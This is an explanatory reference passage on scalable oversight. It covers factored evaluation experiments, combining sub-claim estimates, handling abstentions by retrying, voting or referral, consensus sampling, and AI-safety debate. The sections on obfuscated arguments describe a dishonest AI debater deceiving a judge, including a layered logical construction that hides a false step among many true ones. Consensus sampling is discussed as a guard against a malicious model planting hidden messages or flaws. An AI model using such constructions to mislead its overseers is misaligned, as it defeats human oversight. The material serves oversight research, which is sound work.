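Judges then rated the steps without reading the review or seeing the rest of the tree. Some saw a sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the root claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the sub-claims were. Every step got at least four ratings. Ought combined the ratings with a weakest-link rule, which classed a root claim as true if every step passed and false if any step failed.

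The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. At depth 2, meaning with one layer of sub-claims, a tree had about four steps on average, and the results were:

| | Classed as true | Classed as false |
|---|---|---|
| Claim was true | 10 | 14 |
| Claim was false | 1 | 24 |

That is 34 right out of 49, or 69%. The rule accepted hardly any false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones, which fits the pattern for an AND. Independent steps with a pass rate of about 81% each would be enough to produce this, since only around 42% of true claims would pass four or so steps.

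A claim can be true even if an argument for it fails, so "unknown" is arguably a better label than "false" for the 38 trees that did not pass. The following recount uses the judges' original ratings, but it is this reference's own calculation, not a result Ought reported. With "not validated" counted as "unknown", the judges answered 11 questions and got 10 right. Selective accuracy, which covers only the answered questions, is therefore 91% at 22% coverage, compared with 69% accuracy in the original count. Overall accuracy falls to 20%, because the 24 false claims that the judges declined to validate no longer count as correct.

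With only 11 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the selective accuracy runs from about 62% to 98%. A bigger problem is that Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. One setting was the percentile of the ratings to use for each step, and the other was the threshold that this rating had to exceed. The 69% result uses the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so a step passed if nearly its lowest rating was above 23%. Other settings give very different results (the last two columns are again a recount):

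| Percentile | Threshold | Accuracy | Selective accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 69% | 91% | 22% |
| 1st | 29% | 67% | 90% | 20% |
| 25th | 50% | 59% | 60% | 41% |
| 50th | 75% | 55% | 60% | 20% |

The second and fourth rows have the same coverage, but selective accuracy is 90% in one and 60% in the other. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on new trees. Ought itself called the method brittle, because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

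Its analysis of individual errors, which used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, is more useful. In eight of the nine trees that wrongly passed, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. For example, one claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on immature adults, and no short quotation could correct the misreading. In six of the 12 trees that wrongly failed, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a few quotations. Judges might have flagged both problems if they could have replied "the evidence isn't here".

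The claims were also unusually suited to the method, since the same expert wrote each claim and its tree. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, which may have let them see more of the argument than intended.

### Later experiments with models

Models can now do all the jobs in such an experiment. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. The model splits the claim of success into sub-claims that must all hold and attaches evidence from the agent's log. The evidence can support a sub-claim, undermine it or leave it unverified, for instance when the agent gave up on running a program's tests. In a separate request, a model then estimates the probability of each sub-claim, and multiplying these gives the probability for the root.

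King and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the same estimates. The table gives the calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between the stated probability of success and the actual success rate:

| Rule | Office tasks (192) | Software tasks (187) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Lowest value that any dependence allows | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Minimum (weakest link) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
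| Average | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The weakest-link rule gave scores that were too high because it ignores the number of steps. Five steps at 80% each get a score of 80%, whereas their product is 33%. But the weakest-link rule was slightly better than the product at ranking successes above failures, so it may still be a reasonable way to decide which results to check first.

The product's good calibration doesn't prove that the sub-claims were independent. Models tend to be overconfident, and multiplying their estimates lowers the result, so these two errors may have partly cancelled out. Results from another model support this suspicion. In the main tests on office tasks, the agents succeeded 39% of the time. The average product was also 39% when Qwen-3.8 27B supplied the estimates, but only 15% when GPT-5.6 Sol did.

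Faulty splitting can have the same effect. Three models checked a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's trees for the office tasks and rated only 65% to 80% of the sub-claims as necessary for success. Every unnecessary sub-claim lowers the product, and one that fails can cause a true root claim to be rejected. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) notes that in systems that combine sub-claims with AND, a bad split can make the verdict wrong even if every sub-answer is right.

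In one case that King and colleagues examined, an agent entered an invalid status for a support request, noticed the rejection and corrected it. The tree recorded the mistake but not the correction. The sub-claim about this step got 10%, two others got 95% and 93%, and the root fell to 8%, even though the agent had completed the task. Someone who saw only the 8% would have rejected the work, but someone who opened the tree could go to the 10% step, find the correction in the log and overrule the estimate.

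## What can be done with an unresolved sub-answer?

An overseer that receives an "unknown" can ask again, split the question differently, look for the missing information, take a vote or refer the question to a person. Which of these is worth trying depends on why the answer is missing:

| Option | Helps when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The answerer abstained by chance, for example after a timeout | Nobody can answer the question |
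| Split differently | There is another route to the answer | Every route needs the same missing fact |
| Seek information | The information exists and is within reach | The overseer misjudges what is missing |
| Take a vote | Voters make different mistakes | Voters share a mistake, or good answers don't match |
| Refer to a person | The person has better access, expertise or authority | There are too many referrals, or the person can't judge either |

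### Asking again

In the earlier example of 20 loans, the model gives the correct balance 95% of the time, gives a wrong one 1% of the time and abstains 4% of the time. If the overseer repeats each unanswered question until it gets an answer, and the attempts are independent, each final balance is correct with probability 0.95/0.96. All 20 are correct with probability (0.95/0.96)^20, or about 81%.

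| Policy | Correct total | Wrong total | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| One retry per loan | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Retry until answered | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Retry until answered, but half the abstentions are permanent | 54% | 13% | 33% |

Retrying adds few calls, bringing the average to about 1.04 per step. But wrong totals rise from 8% to 19% of all questions, because some of the trees resolved by retrying contain errors. The totals from these trees are 81% correct, the same as the totals that needed no retry, so retrying is worthwhile if 81% is good enough.

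The last row assumes that the bank has closed its records for 2% of the loans. Retrying can't produce those balances, so a third of the totals stay unresolved.

The best outcome for an unanswerable question requires the answerer to abstain every time. If it abstains 90% of the time and invents an answer the other 10%, an overseer that keeps asking has a 65% chance of receiving an invented answer within ten attempts. The overseer should therefore limit the number of attempts and record the abstentions, since an answer that follows nine abstentions deserves less trust than one given at the first attempt.

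### Finding another route

The overseer could also look for total debt in the supplier's audited accounts, which takes one step instead of 20. It would have to check that the two questions have the same answer, since the accounts may be months old.

Splitting a question further is riskier. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model splits a problem, solves the parts and merges the solutions. The paper estimates the system's accuracy by multiplying the chances of splitting correctly, merging correctly and getting each part right. Under this formula, splitting can beat a direct answer only if the splitting and merging together are more reliable than the direct answer, and so is each part.

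Those conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If splitting, merging and each of three sub-answers are right 95% of the time, the final answer is right 0.95^5, or 77%, of the time, which is better than a direct answer that is right 70% of the time. If the sub-answers are right only 90% of the time, the figure falls to 66%, which is worse than answering directly.

The experiments show a similar crossover. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on taking one letter from each word in a list and joining the letters. Splitting the task was better than step-by-step prompting only on long lists. With worked examples of the task, the crossover came between 20 and 50 words. If an overseer is stuck on an already small question, splitting it again will probably not help much.

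The same system can also recover from errors when it merges sub-solutions. The merge prompt contains the parent problem, the sub-problems and their solutions, and allows the model to correct any mistakes it finds. Suppose a faulty split produces the sub-problem "Reverse the following list:" with no list attached. The model can detect that the list is missing, ignore the sub-solution, and try to solve the parent problem directly.

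Recovering from an unresolved sub-answer works best when the gap is visible. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found that wrong answers to sub-problems often carried over to the parent problem. Recovery also depends on the model being able to solve the parent problem directly, but in recursive oversight the overseer split the question because it was too hard to solve that way. Correlated errors are also a problem because the same model does every step. If it misunderstands "solvent" when it answers the sub-question, it may well make the same mistake when it merges the answers.

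### Seeking the missing information

To look for information, the overseer must first work out what kind is missing. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, built a benchmark called ConfuseBench to test this. It has 650 cases of three kinds, each with its own remedy:

- The documents lack a necessary fact, so the model should search for more.
- The question is ambiguous, so the model should ask the user what they meant.
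- The documents contain the answer but the model failed to find it, so the model should reason for longer.

Models often chose the wrong remedy. GPT-4o was right 49% of the time, and the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 55% of the time. Always choosing "ask the user" would be right for 38% of the full set. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases with missing documents and 20% of those beyond its ability. In one example, a user wants a yoga class in New York, but the search has returned documents about London. The model asks whether the user means London instead of searching again.

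Liu and colleagues got better results by having the model write its follow-up question and then examining it. If the follow-up has a single factual answer, the model should search. If several answers would be reasonable, only the user can choose between them. If the follow-up just repeats the original question, the model probably hasn't understood it and should reason for longer.

A model's follow-up question may ask for clarification or for a fact the model doesn't know. One way to tell which is to give the model a made-up answer to its question and ask it for a different answer. A model that asked "Which city?" can easily name another city, but one that asked for a fact it doesn't know tends to repeat the made-up answer. This procedure raised GPT-4o's score from 49% to 61%.

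These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may diagnose themselves better. A more lasting limitation is that every case in the benchmark has some remedy. Liu and colleagues accept that a question such as what the weather will be in 2050 should get "I don't know", but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model stops looking when it should. In the supplier example, an overseer could use its whole budget searching newspapers for lawsuits that only the closed court register would list.

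New information also has to be independent of the old. A third audit would not settle the solvency dispute if the auditor copied its figures from the favourable audit.

### Voting when voters can abstain

Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if all three are wrong (0.2³ = 0.8%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%), so it is wrong 10.4% of the time.

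Now let the voters abstain, and count only the votes cast. How much this helps depends on which answers the abstentions replace:

| Each voter: right / wrong / abstains | Vote right | Vote wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% / 0% | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% |
| 80% / 5% / 15% (abstentions replace errors) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| 68% / 17% / 15% (abstentions fall at random) | 80.4% | 8.8% | 10.7% |
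| 65% / 20% / 15% (abstentions replace right answers) | 76.2% | 11.8% | 12.0% |

In the second row, the vote is wrong if wrong votes outnumber right ones. That happens with three wrong votes (0.01%), two wrong and one right (0.60%), two wrong and one abstention (0.11%), or one wrong and two abstentions (0.34%). Ties occur when one voter is right, one is wrong and one abstains (3.6%), or when all three abstain (0.3%).

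So a voter that abstains only when it would have been wrong improves the vote a great deal, but one that abstains when it would have been right makes the vote worse than if nobody could abstain. The second row almost exactly matches the 95%, 1% and 4% of the loan example, so three mediocre voters that abstain only when they would have been wrong can together match the fairly reliable answerer assumed there.

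Correlated errors remove the benefit of voting but not of abstaining. If all three voters always give the same reply, the vote is wrong as often as a single voter would be, which is 20% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second.

### Why known gaps are easier to repair

Coding theory, which studies how to send messages over unreliable channels, similarly distinguishes erasures from errors. An erasure is a symbol the receiver knows is missing, while an error is a wrong symbol that looks normal.

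Suppose any two valid messages differ in at least d places. If up to d − 1 symbols are missing, only one valid message fits the rest, so the receiver can recover it. If symbols are wrong, the receiver picks the nearest valid message, which is guaranteed to work only for up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. For example, writing a digit five times gives d = 5, so the receiver can recover the digit when four copies are missing but is guaranteed to recover it only if no more than two are wrong.

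Suppose a bank states the combined balance of five loans. If one individual balance is missing, the overseer can work it out by subtraction. If one is wrong, the overseer can tell that the figures don't add up, but not which balance to correct.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) applies the theory of erasures to groups of AI agents that check one another's work. Agents may abstain, checks may return nothing and messages may get lost, but some of the missing results can be deduced from those that remain.

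For example, suppose a trade association certifies a supplier only if it has a licence, is solvent and has no pending lawsuits. A certificate would settle all three questions, even if the overseer had answered none of them. A refusal would show only that at least one condition fails. If the association refuses and the overseer knows the licence is valid, the supplier must be insolvent, facing a lawsuit or both, but the overseer can't tell which. Rechecking the same evidence won't help. If the court register then opens and lists no lawsuits, the overseer can conclude that the supplier is insolvent.

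Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call such a stuck group a certificate-stopping set. They predict what share of claims will stay unresolved in large networks and show how adding overlapping checks can free small groups. But they assume every definite result is correct and explicitly exclude correlated failures. Without those assumptions, one wrong result could lead to others, because the logic treats every definite result as certain.

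### Discarding suspect answers

A system can treat a likely error as a missing answer. MAKER, which solved the million-step puzzle, does this by discarding badly formatted replies. Developers usually try to repair such replies, but Meyerson and colleagues argue that a model that gets the format wrong may also have made a reasoning error, and discarding a reply wastes little work when each step is tiny.

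If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability:

- p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With k = 3 and the voters from the table, right votes outnumber wrong ones by 4 to 1 if there are no abstentions, and the wrong answer wins one time in 65, or 1.5%. If 15 of the 20 percentage points of error become abstentions, the ratio rises to 16 to 1, and the wrong answer wins about one time in 4,100. The average number of calls also falls, from about 4.8 to about 4.0, because fewer wrong votes have to be outweighed. Over 20 steps, the chance of getting every step right rises from 73% to 99.5%.

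These figures hold only if votes are independent and the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If the voters are right only 40% of the time on some question, perhaps because they all learned from the same outdated article, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time at k = 3 and 98% at k = 10, so more voting makes the mistake more likely. Discarding badly formatted replies can remove some shared errors, but not false beliefs in well-formatted replies.

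MAKER also has no way to leave a step unanswered, because it keeps sampling until one answer is far enough ahead of the others. That suits a puzzle where every step has a solution. An overseer asking about sealed court records would need a limit on sampling, because it might not be able to find the answer.

### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of iterated amplification, considered a related problem in 2016. If an agent acts badly 1% of the time, and a stronger system combines ten of its decisions and fails if any one of them is bad, the stronger system fails almost 10% of the time. Combining ten of those systems in the same way raises the failure rate to about 63%. Each round of amplification adds ability but makes failure more likely, so Christiano proposed alternating these rounds with rounds of "reliability amplification".

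His basic scheme uses three copies of the agent. They discuss the decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approval. If each copy fails with probability e, there are three cases:

- If all three copies are good, so is the result.
- If two or more are bad, the result may be bad, but this happens only about 3e² of the time.
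- If exactly one is bad, which happens about 3e of the time, the result depends on whether the two good copies can recognise each other's proposals as good.

Picking at random in the last case would give a failure rate of about e, so the vote would achieve nothing. If the good copies always recognise each other, only the second case remains and the failure rate falls from order e to order e². At e = 1%, the failure rate is about 0.03%, and a combination of ten such decisions would fail about 0.3% of the time. Christiano expected that the failure rate would usually fall by only some constant factor, because good agents will sometimes fail to agree.

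The scheme can be adapted to abstain unless all three copies agree. If good copies always agreed with each other, it would abstain on about 3% of decisions and act badly on about one in a million. But the rest of the tree would then have to deal with the gap left by each abstention.

Matching answers doesn't always work. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the 100 at random. Three copies will almost always give three different answers. If the good copies can't recognise each other's answers as good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate can't fall below 1%. This is a problem for open-ended sub-questions such as "What is the main risk in this contract?"

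Christiano also assumed that the copies have roughly equal abilities, since a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could persuade them, and that no input is likely to make the agent fail. If a question makes the agent fail 60% of the time, a majority of three independent copies fails 65% of the time. He treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem.

### Voting on whether an answer is acceptable

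When a question has many good answers, voters can judge a proposed answer instead of trying to match it. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have one model write an answer and several checkers vote on it. If too few approve, the model keeps writing new answers until one passes.

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, then received a scripted objection asserting a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong 62 times out of 100. Copies of the same model checked the answers and approved about 73% of the right ones and 21% of the wrong ones. Requiring four approvals out of six reduced the error rate among accepted answers to 15.6%, at about 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. The system rejected well over half of the answers.

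Watts and Sokol prove that enough checkers can make errors as rare as one likes, provided some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one. Correlated errors can violate that condition. If all the checkers find one wrong answer especially convincing, a stricter threshold will favour it.

They estimated that achieving an error rate of one in a trillion would cost 50 times as much as an unchecked answer if all wrong answers were equally convincing, and about 109 times as much if some were more convincing than others. Even the second estimate is a huge extrapolation, because it is based on only 100 sampled answers to one problem. That sample could easily miss a rare answer that fools every checker.

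The checkers could also approve an "unknown" that comes with a good reason. Otherwise, the system would keep rewriting its answer to an impossible question until the checkers approved a false answer.

### Letting voters learn when to abstain

If voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, and *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends it to voters that can abstain.

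Each agent first answers a series of practice questions and finds out whether it was right. From its record, it calculates how likely it is that its true accuracy is above 50%. It takes part in the final vote only if that probability exceeds a threshold. Write pᵢ for agent i's accuracy, qᵢ for its chance of voting and T for the number of rounds, including the final one. The final vote is then right with probability at least:

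- 1 − exp(−M² / 2V), where M = Σ (2pᵢ − 1)qᵢ and V = Σ [(T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4]

M is the expected number of correct votes minus the expected number of wrong ones. As the number of agents grows, the chance that the group's vote is correct approaches 100%, as long as average accuracy stays above 50% by a fixed margin and competent agents keep some minimum chance of voting.

In Karge's simulations, half the agents are right 75% of the time and half only 35%, with 19 practice questions. With 50 agents and a threshold of 50%, the model implies that the vote is right about 73% of the time if everybody votes and about 99% if agents with poor records abstain. The formula guarantees only 17% in that case, which is far too low to be much use for a small panel. Too high a threshold makes the vote worse, because most of the good agents also fail to meet it on 19 questions and abstain.

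The proof assumes that agents err independently, and Karge leaves correlated voters to future work. It also requires practice questions with known answers that resemble the real question. An agent's record shows its accuracy in general, not on the question at hand, so an agent that is good at reading accounts would still vote when the accounts are missing a page.

### Answering only where models agree

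Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, take a different approach, meant for dangers that nobody can detect by reading an answer, such as a hidden message or a planted flaw in a program. It uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The steps are:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Ask all k models how probable they consider that answer.
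3. Accept it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer fails, start again, up to R times in total, then abstain.

Suppose k is 3 and s is 2. If the three models assign an answer probabilities of 30%, 20% and 1%, the system accepts it with probability 10.5/17, or 62%. If only one model would ever give the answer, the two lowest probabilities are zero and the system never accepts it, so a single malicious model can't get its own peculiar answer accepted.

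If the system can make up to R attempts before abstaining, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. Raising R makes abstention rarer but weakens this guarantee. In an example with two safe models out of three, whose answers overlap by 20%, the system abstains at most 0.9^R of the time. Getting that below 1% takes 44 attempts, so the bound on risk is 44 times the safe models' average. The bound applies to each question separately, so risk can build up over a tree of questions.

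The proof doesn't require models to err independently, but correlated errors can still make the guarantee worthless. If the "safe" models all believe the same falsehood, their average risk on that question is high, and R times that risk may exceed 100%. Kalai and colleagues also warn that the outputs of even harmless models may overlap very little, especially on long answers. The system then abstains although every model had a good answer, so an overseer shouldn't take such an abstention as a sign that evidence is missing.

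### Referring the question to a person

Suppose the overseer sends every missing loan balance to a person who always finds the right figure. The share of correct totals rises to 0.99^20, or 82%, barely above the 81% from independent retries. The other 18% contain at least one wrong balance that the model gave confidently, so the person never saw it. Referral does much better than retrying when the model can never find the missing balances but the person can, for example because they have the authority to request the bank's closed records. In the earlier case where half the abstentions were permanent, retries produced only 54% correct totals.

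The number of referrals also grows with the number of questions in the tree. At a 4% abstention rate, checking 20 loans per supplier leads to an average of 0.8 referrals per supplier, or about 800 for 1,000 suppliers. The overseer can reduce this number by first combining the answers it already has. If one of them shows that a supplier's licence is forged, for example, the other questions about that supplier are irrelevant.

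When "solvent" is ambiguous, it makes sense to ask the buyer, who knows which meaning matters. Resolving a technical dispute requires a person with more expertise than the model, and such people are often unavailable. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o supplied the clarifications in place of a human user, so the results don't show how well real people would clarify questions.

A human reviewer who sees only the favourable audit will probably reach the same wrong conclusion as a model that saw only that audit, so the referral should include the conflicting documents and a note of what the system has already tried. If a fire has destroyed the court's records, the reviewer can't supply the answer either, but can decide whether to sign the contract without it.

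## What can an honest debater say when it cannot locate the error?

Asking again, voting and referral all start from a sub-answer the overseer knows is unresolved. An honest debater can face a harder problem when it knows that its opponent's argument contains an error but not which step is wrong. The most it can truthfully say is that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

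### Physics debates between people

Researchers at OpenAI came across this problem when they had people act out debates (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020, *Writeup*). Two people who understood a physics problem debated it in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. In one problem, taken like the others from the book *Thinking Physics*, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

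The first debates were free-form, and they didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers then split debates into rounds:

1. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims.
2. Each raises objections to the other's claims.
3. Each concedes or challenges the objections it receives.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
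5. When no challenged objections remain, or the rounds run out, the judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

Under these rules, an argument stands unless the opponent can show a flaw in it, so a debater who says "I know it's wrong but I can't find the mistake" loses.

Beth Barnes, one of the researchers, ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets would reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where. The judge could perhaps have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler, but the debate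 has rounds so that a judge doesn't have to weigh two large arguments in a field they don't understand.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), named this the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that obfuscation emerges naturally in debates. Barnes was more cautious in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). She said the team had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that they would be hard to refute, but had not robustly shown this by experiment. She called "experiments" "a slightly strong word" for the debates. The work gives good reason to think the tactic exists, but doesn't measure how often it succeeds against a competent opponent.

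### Two claims, at least one of them false

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two very large secret primes. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Computers can quickly confirm that a number this size is not prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find the factors.

| | Honest: it is composite | Dishonest: it is prime |
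|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | A certain lemma is true | It has no prime factor smaller than K |
| Claim 2 | The lemma implies that a test which labels the number composite is always right to do so | It has no prime factor larger than K |

The dishonest debater picks K so that, as far as either side can tell, both of its claims are equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false. If it could always tell which, it could keep narrowing the range and find a factor within about a thousand steps. Since it can't, it can only say that at least one claim is wrong and that it doesn't know which.

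The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof that the test works contains an error it cannot locate. If both sides keep expanding their arguments, each argument ends at a small step that one debater calls correct and the other calls only very probably correct. The steps the judge checks are all correct in the honest argument and almost all correct in the dishonest one.

Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, and the dishonest one has a single false step. A judge checks 100 random steps of one argument and finds no error. The sound argument would always pass this check, but the flawed one would also pass 90% of the time. If the judge began with 50% confidence that the argument was sound, the result should raise that confidence to only about 53%. Checking all 1,000 steps would settle the matter, but then the debate would serve no purpose, because each side could just write out its whole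 argument for a checker to read.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is far easier than factoring a huge number. If so, the opponent's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there isn't one, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists.

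That reply is harder to make about physics. Many honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, are long and can fail because of one wrong step. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, which reached about 30 and over 20 claims long before either was complete. An expert may also find a dishonest argument suspicious because experience suggests that it approaches the problem oddly. That is a good reason, but it's hard to turn into steps that a judge can check.

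They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw, which requires the argument to be either small or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. For example, if a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are false, 30 random checks of a failed argument will find a false step about 96% of the time. If one false step is enough to make the argument fail, the same number of checks will find that step 3% of the time.

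### How to hide a false step

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that makes the error as hard to find as the dishonest debater likes. Write "P → Q" for "P implies Q", which is false only if P is true and Q is false. The debater wants to defend a false claim, F. It picks some unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues:

- (1) A
- (2) A → F

If both were true, F would also be true. Exactly one is false. The error is in (1) if A is false and in (2) if A is true.

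The debater then picks two more statements, B and C, each with a 50% chance of being true. It supports (1) with "B → A" and "(B → A) → A", and supports (2) in the same way using C. This gives four claims, with the following truth values:

| Facts | B → A | (B → A) → A | C → (A → F) | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |
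| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |

There is still only one false claim, but it could now be any of the four, with a 25% chance each. The form of the claims ensures this. If the debater had supported (1) with "B" and "B → A", a false B would have introduced an error even when A was true. When "¬B → A" replaces "B", a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false one splits into one true and one false.

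Each further layer doubles the number of claims without adding an error. After ten layers there are 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. An opponent that chooses a branch at random at each layer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. To defend the false claim that a supplier is solvent, the dishonest debater might assert that the supplier's stock would cover its short-term loans, and that a supplier in that position is solvent. An opponent that knows about the insolvency from another source may not know which assertion is wrong. The dishonest debater then supports both assertions in the same way.

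Something similar can happen in counting problems. In the earlier example of primes below one billion, Bob could always pick a half that Alice had miscounted. Suppose instead that both debaters know the total but can otherwise count exactly only in ranges of about 1,000 numbers, and must estimate larger ones. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high and spreads the excess as evenly as she can. Twenty halvings produce about a million small ranges, and only about eight contain an error, so Bob has about a 1 in 131,000 chance of reaching one by guessing.

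Earlier proofs that debate favours the truth assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step. Those proofs did not rule out that an honest debater with limited computing power might fail to find it. For limited debaters, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described ways of avoiding obfuscated arguments as a subject of active research.

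### Scoring a debater that is unsure

If the honest debater can't name the false step, it can at least say how likely each step is to be true. But a debate with only a winner and a loser penalizes it for doing so. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and its opponent says 99.99%. The opponent's answer looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98% of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

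Their solution is to train debaters to maximise an average score, using a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Under a logarithmic rule, each debater scores the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be the case. The units are called nats, and scores closer to zero are better:

| | Honest: 98% | Exaggerated: 99.99% | Retreat to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true (98% of cases) | −0.020 | −0.0001 | −0.693 |
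| Claim is false (2% of cases) | −3.912 | −9.210 | −0.693 |
| Average | −0.098 | −0.184 | −0.693 |

The exaggerator gains 0.02 nats when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false. On average it loses 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 0.09 nats.

The last column shows a debater that believes the claim is 98% likely but says 50% to avoid committing itself. On average, it scores about 0.6 nats worse than it would by answering honestly, a far larger loss than the exaggerator's. So this rule discourages false ignorance as well as false confidence, while a debater that really has no idea does best by saying 50%.

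The rule works only if somebody can find out whether the claim is true, or can at least estimate its probability very precisely. In the honest physics arguments, the largest disagreement over a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater. Under the scoring rule, if the honest debater says 99.9% and its opponent says 96%, the honest debater has the better expected score only if the judge's own probability is above about 98.9%. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect that of a judge.

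### "Not both" without saying which

Separate probabilities also leave out what the honest debater knows about how the claims are related. In the factoring example, the honest debater might give each of the dishonest claims a 50% probability of being true. A judge who treated the claims as independent would conclude that both are true with probability 25%, even though the honest debater is sure they can't both be true.

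Barnes and Christiano therefore require conditional answers. When a debater makes several claims, both sides judge each one assuming the earlier ones are correct. The honest debater gives "no factor smaller than K" a probability of 50%. It then gives "no factor larger than K" a probability of 0%, because if no factor is smaller than K, one must be larger. The probability that both claims are true is 50% × 0% = 0%.

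The honest debater can also handle long arguments by rating each step on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is false and each is equally suspect, it gives the first step a 999/1,000 probability of being true, the second 998/999, and so on down to 0 for the last. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0 that the whole argument is sound. Rating every step at 99.9% independently would imply a 37% chance.

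So an honest debater can state exactly what it knows without locating the error, but the judge still needs a reason to believe it. If the debate moves to the claim "no factor larger than K", the judge has to assume the first claim, and the 0% is right only if the number is composite. The honest debater's evidence that it is composite is its own proof, and the opponent can again reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere. A judge who forgot this assumption and checked the second claim alone might find it true.

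### Making an evasive debater commit

In the free-form debates, dishonest debaters often refused to take a position. When one honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the opponent pretended not to understand what "density varying" meant and asked another question instead of answering. The structured rounds make evasion harder because the next round has to be about a particular claim and objection.

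A debater can still be vague about what its claims mean. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower as the air escapes, so its displacement increases and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't imply a spill. If it includes the air, an increase would imply a spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could choose whichever meaning helped it answer the objection.

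Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The system saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask that copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack. It can reply in several ways:

- If it consistently picks one meaning, the opponent attacks the step that fails under that meaning.
- If its answers vary, the opponent asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.
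- If it avoids the question, the opponent can quote the evasion whenever the debater tries to rely on the claim.

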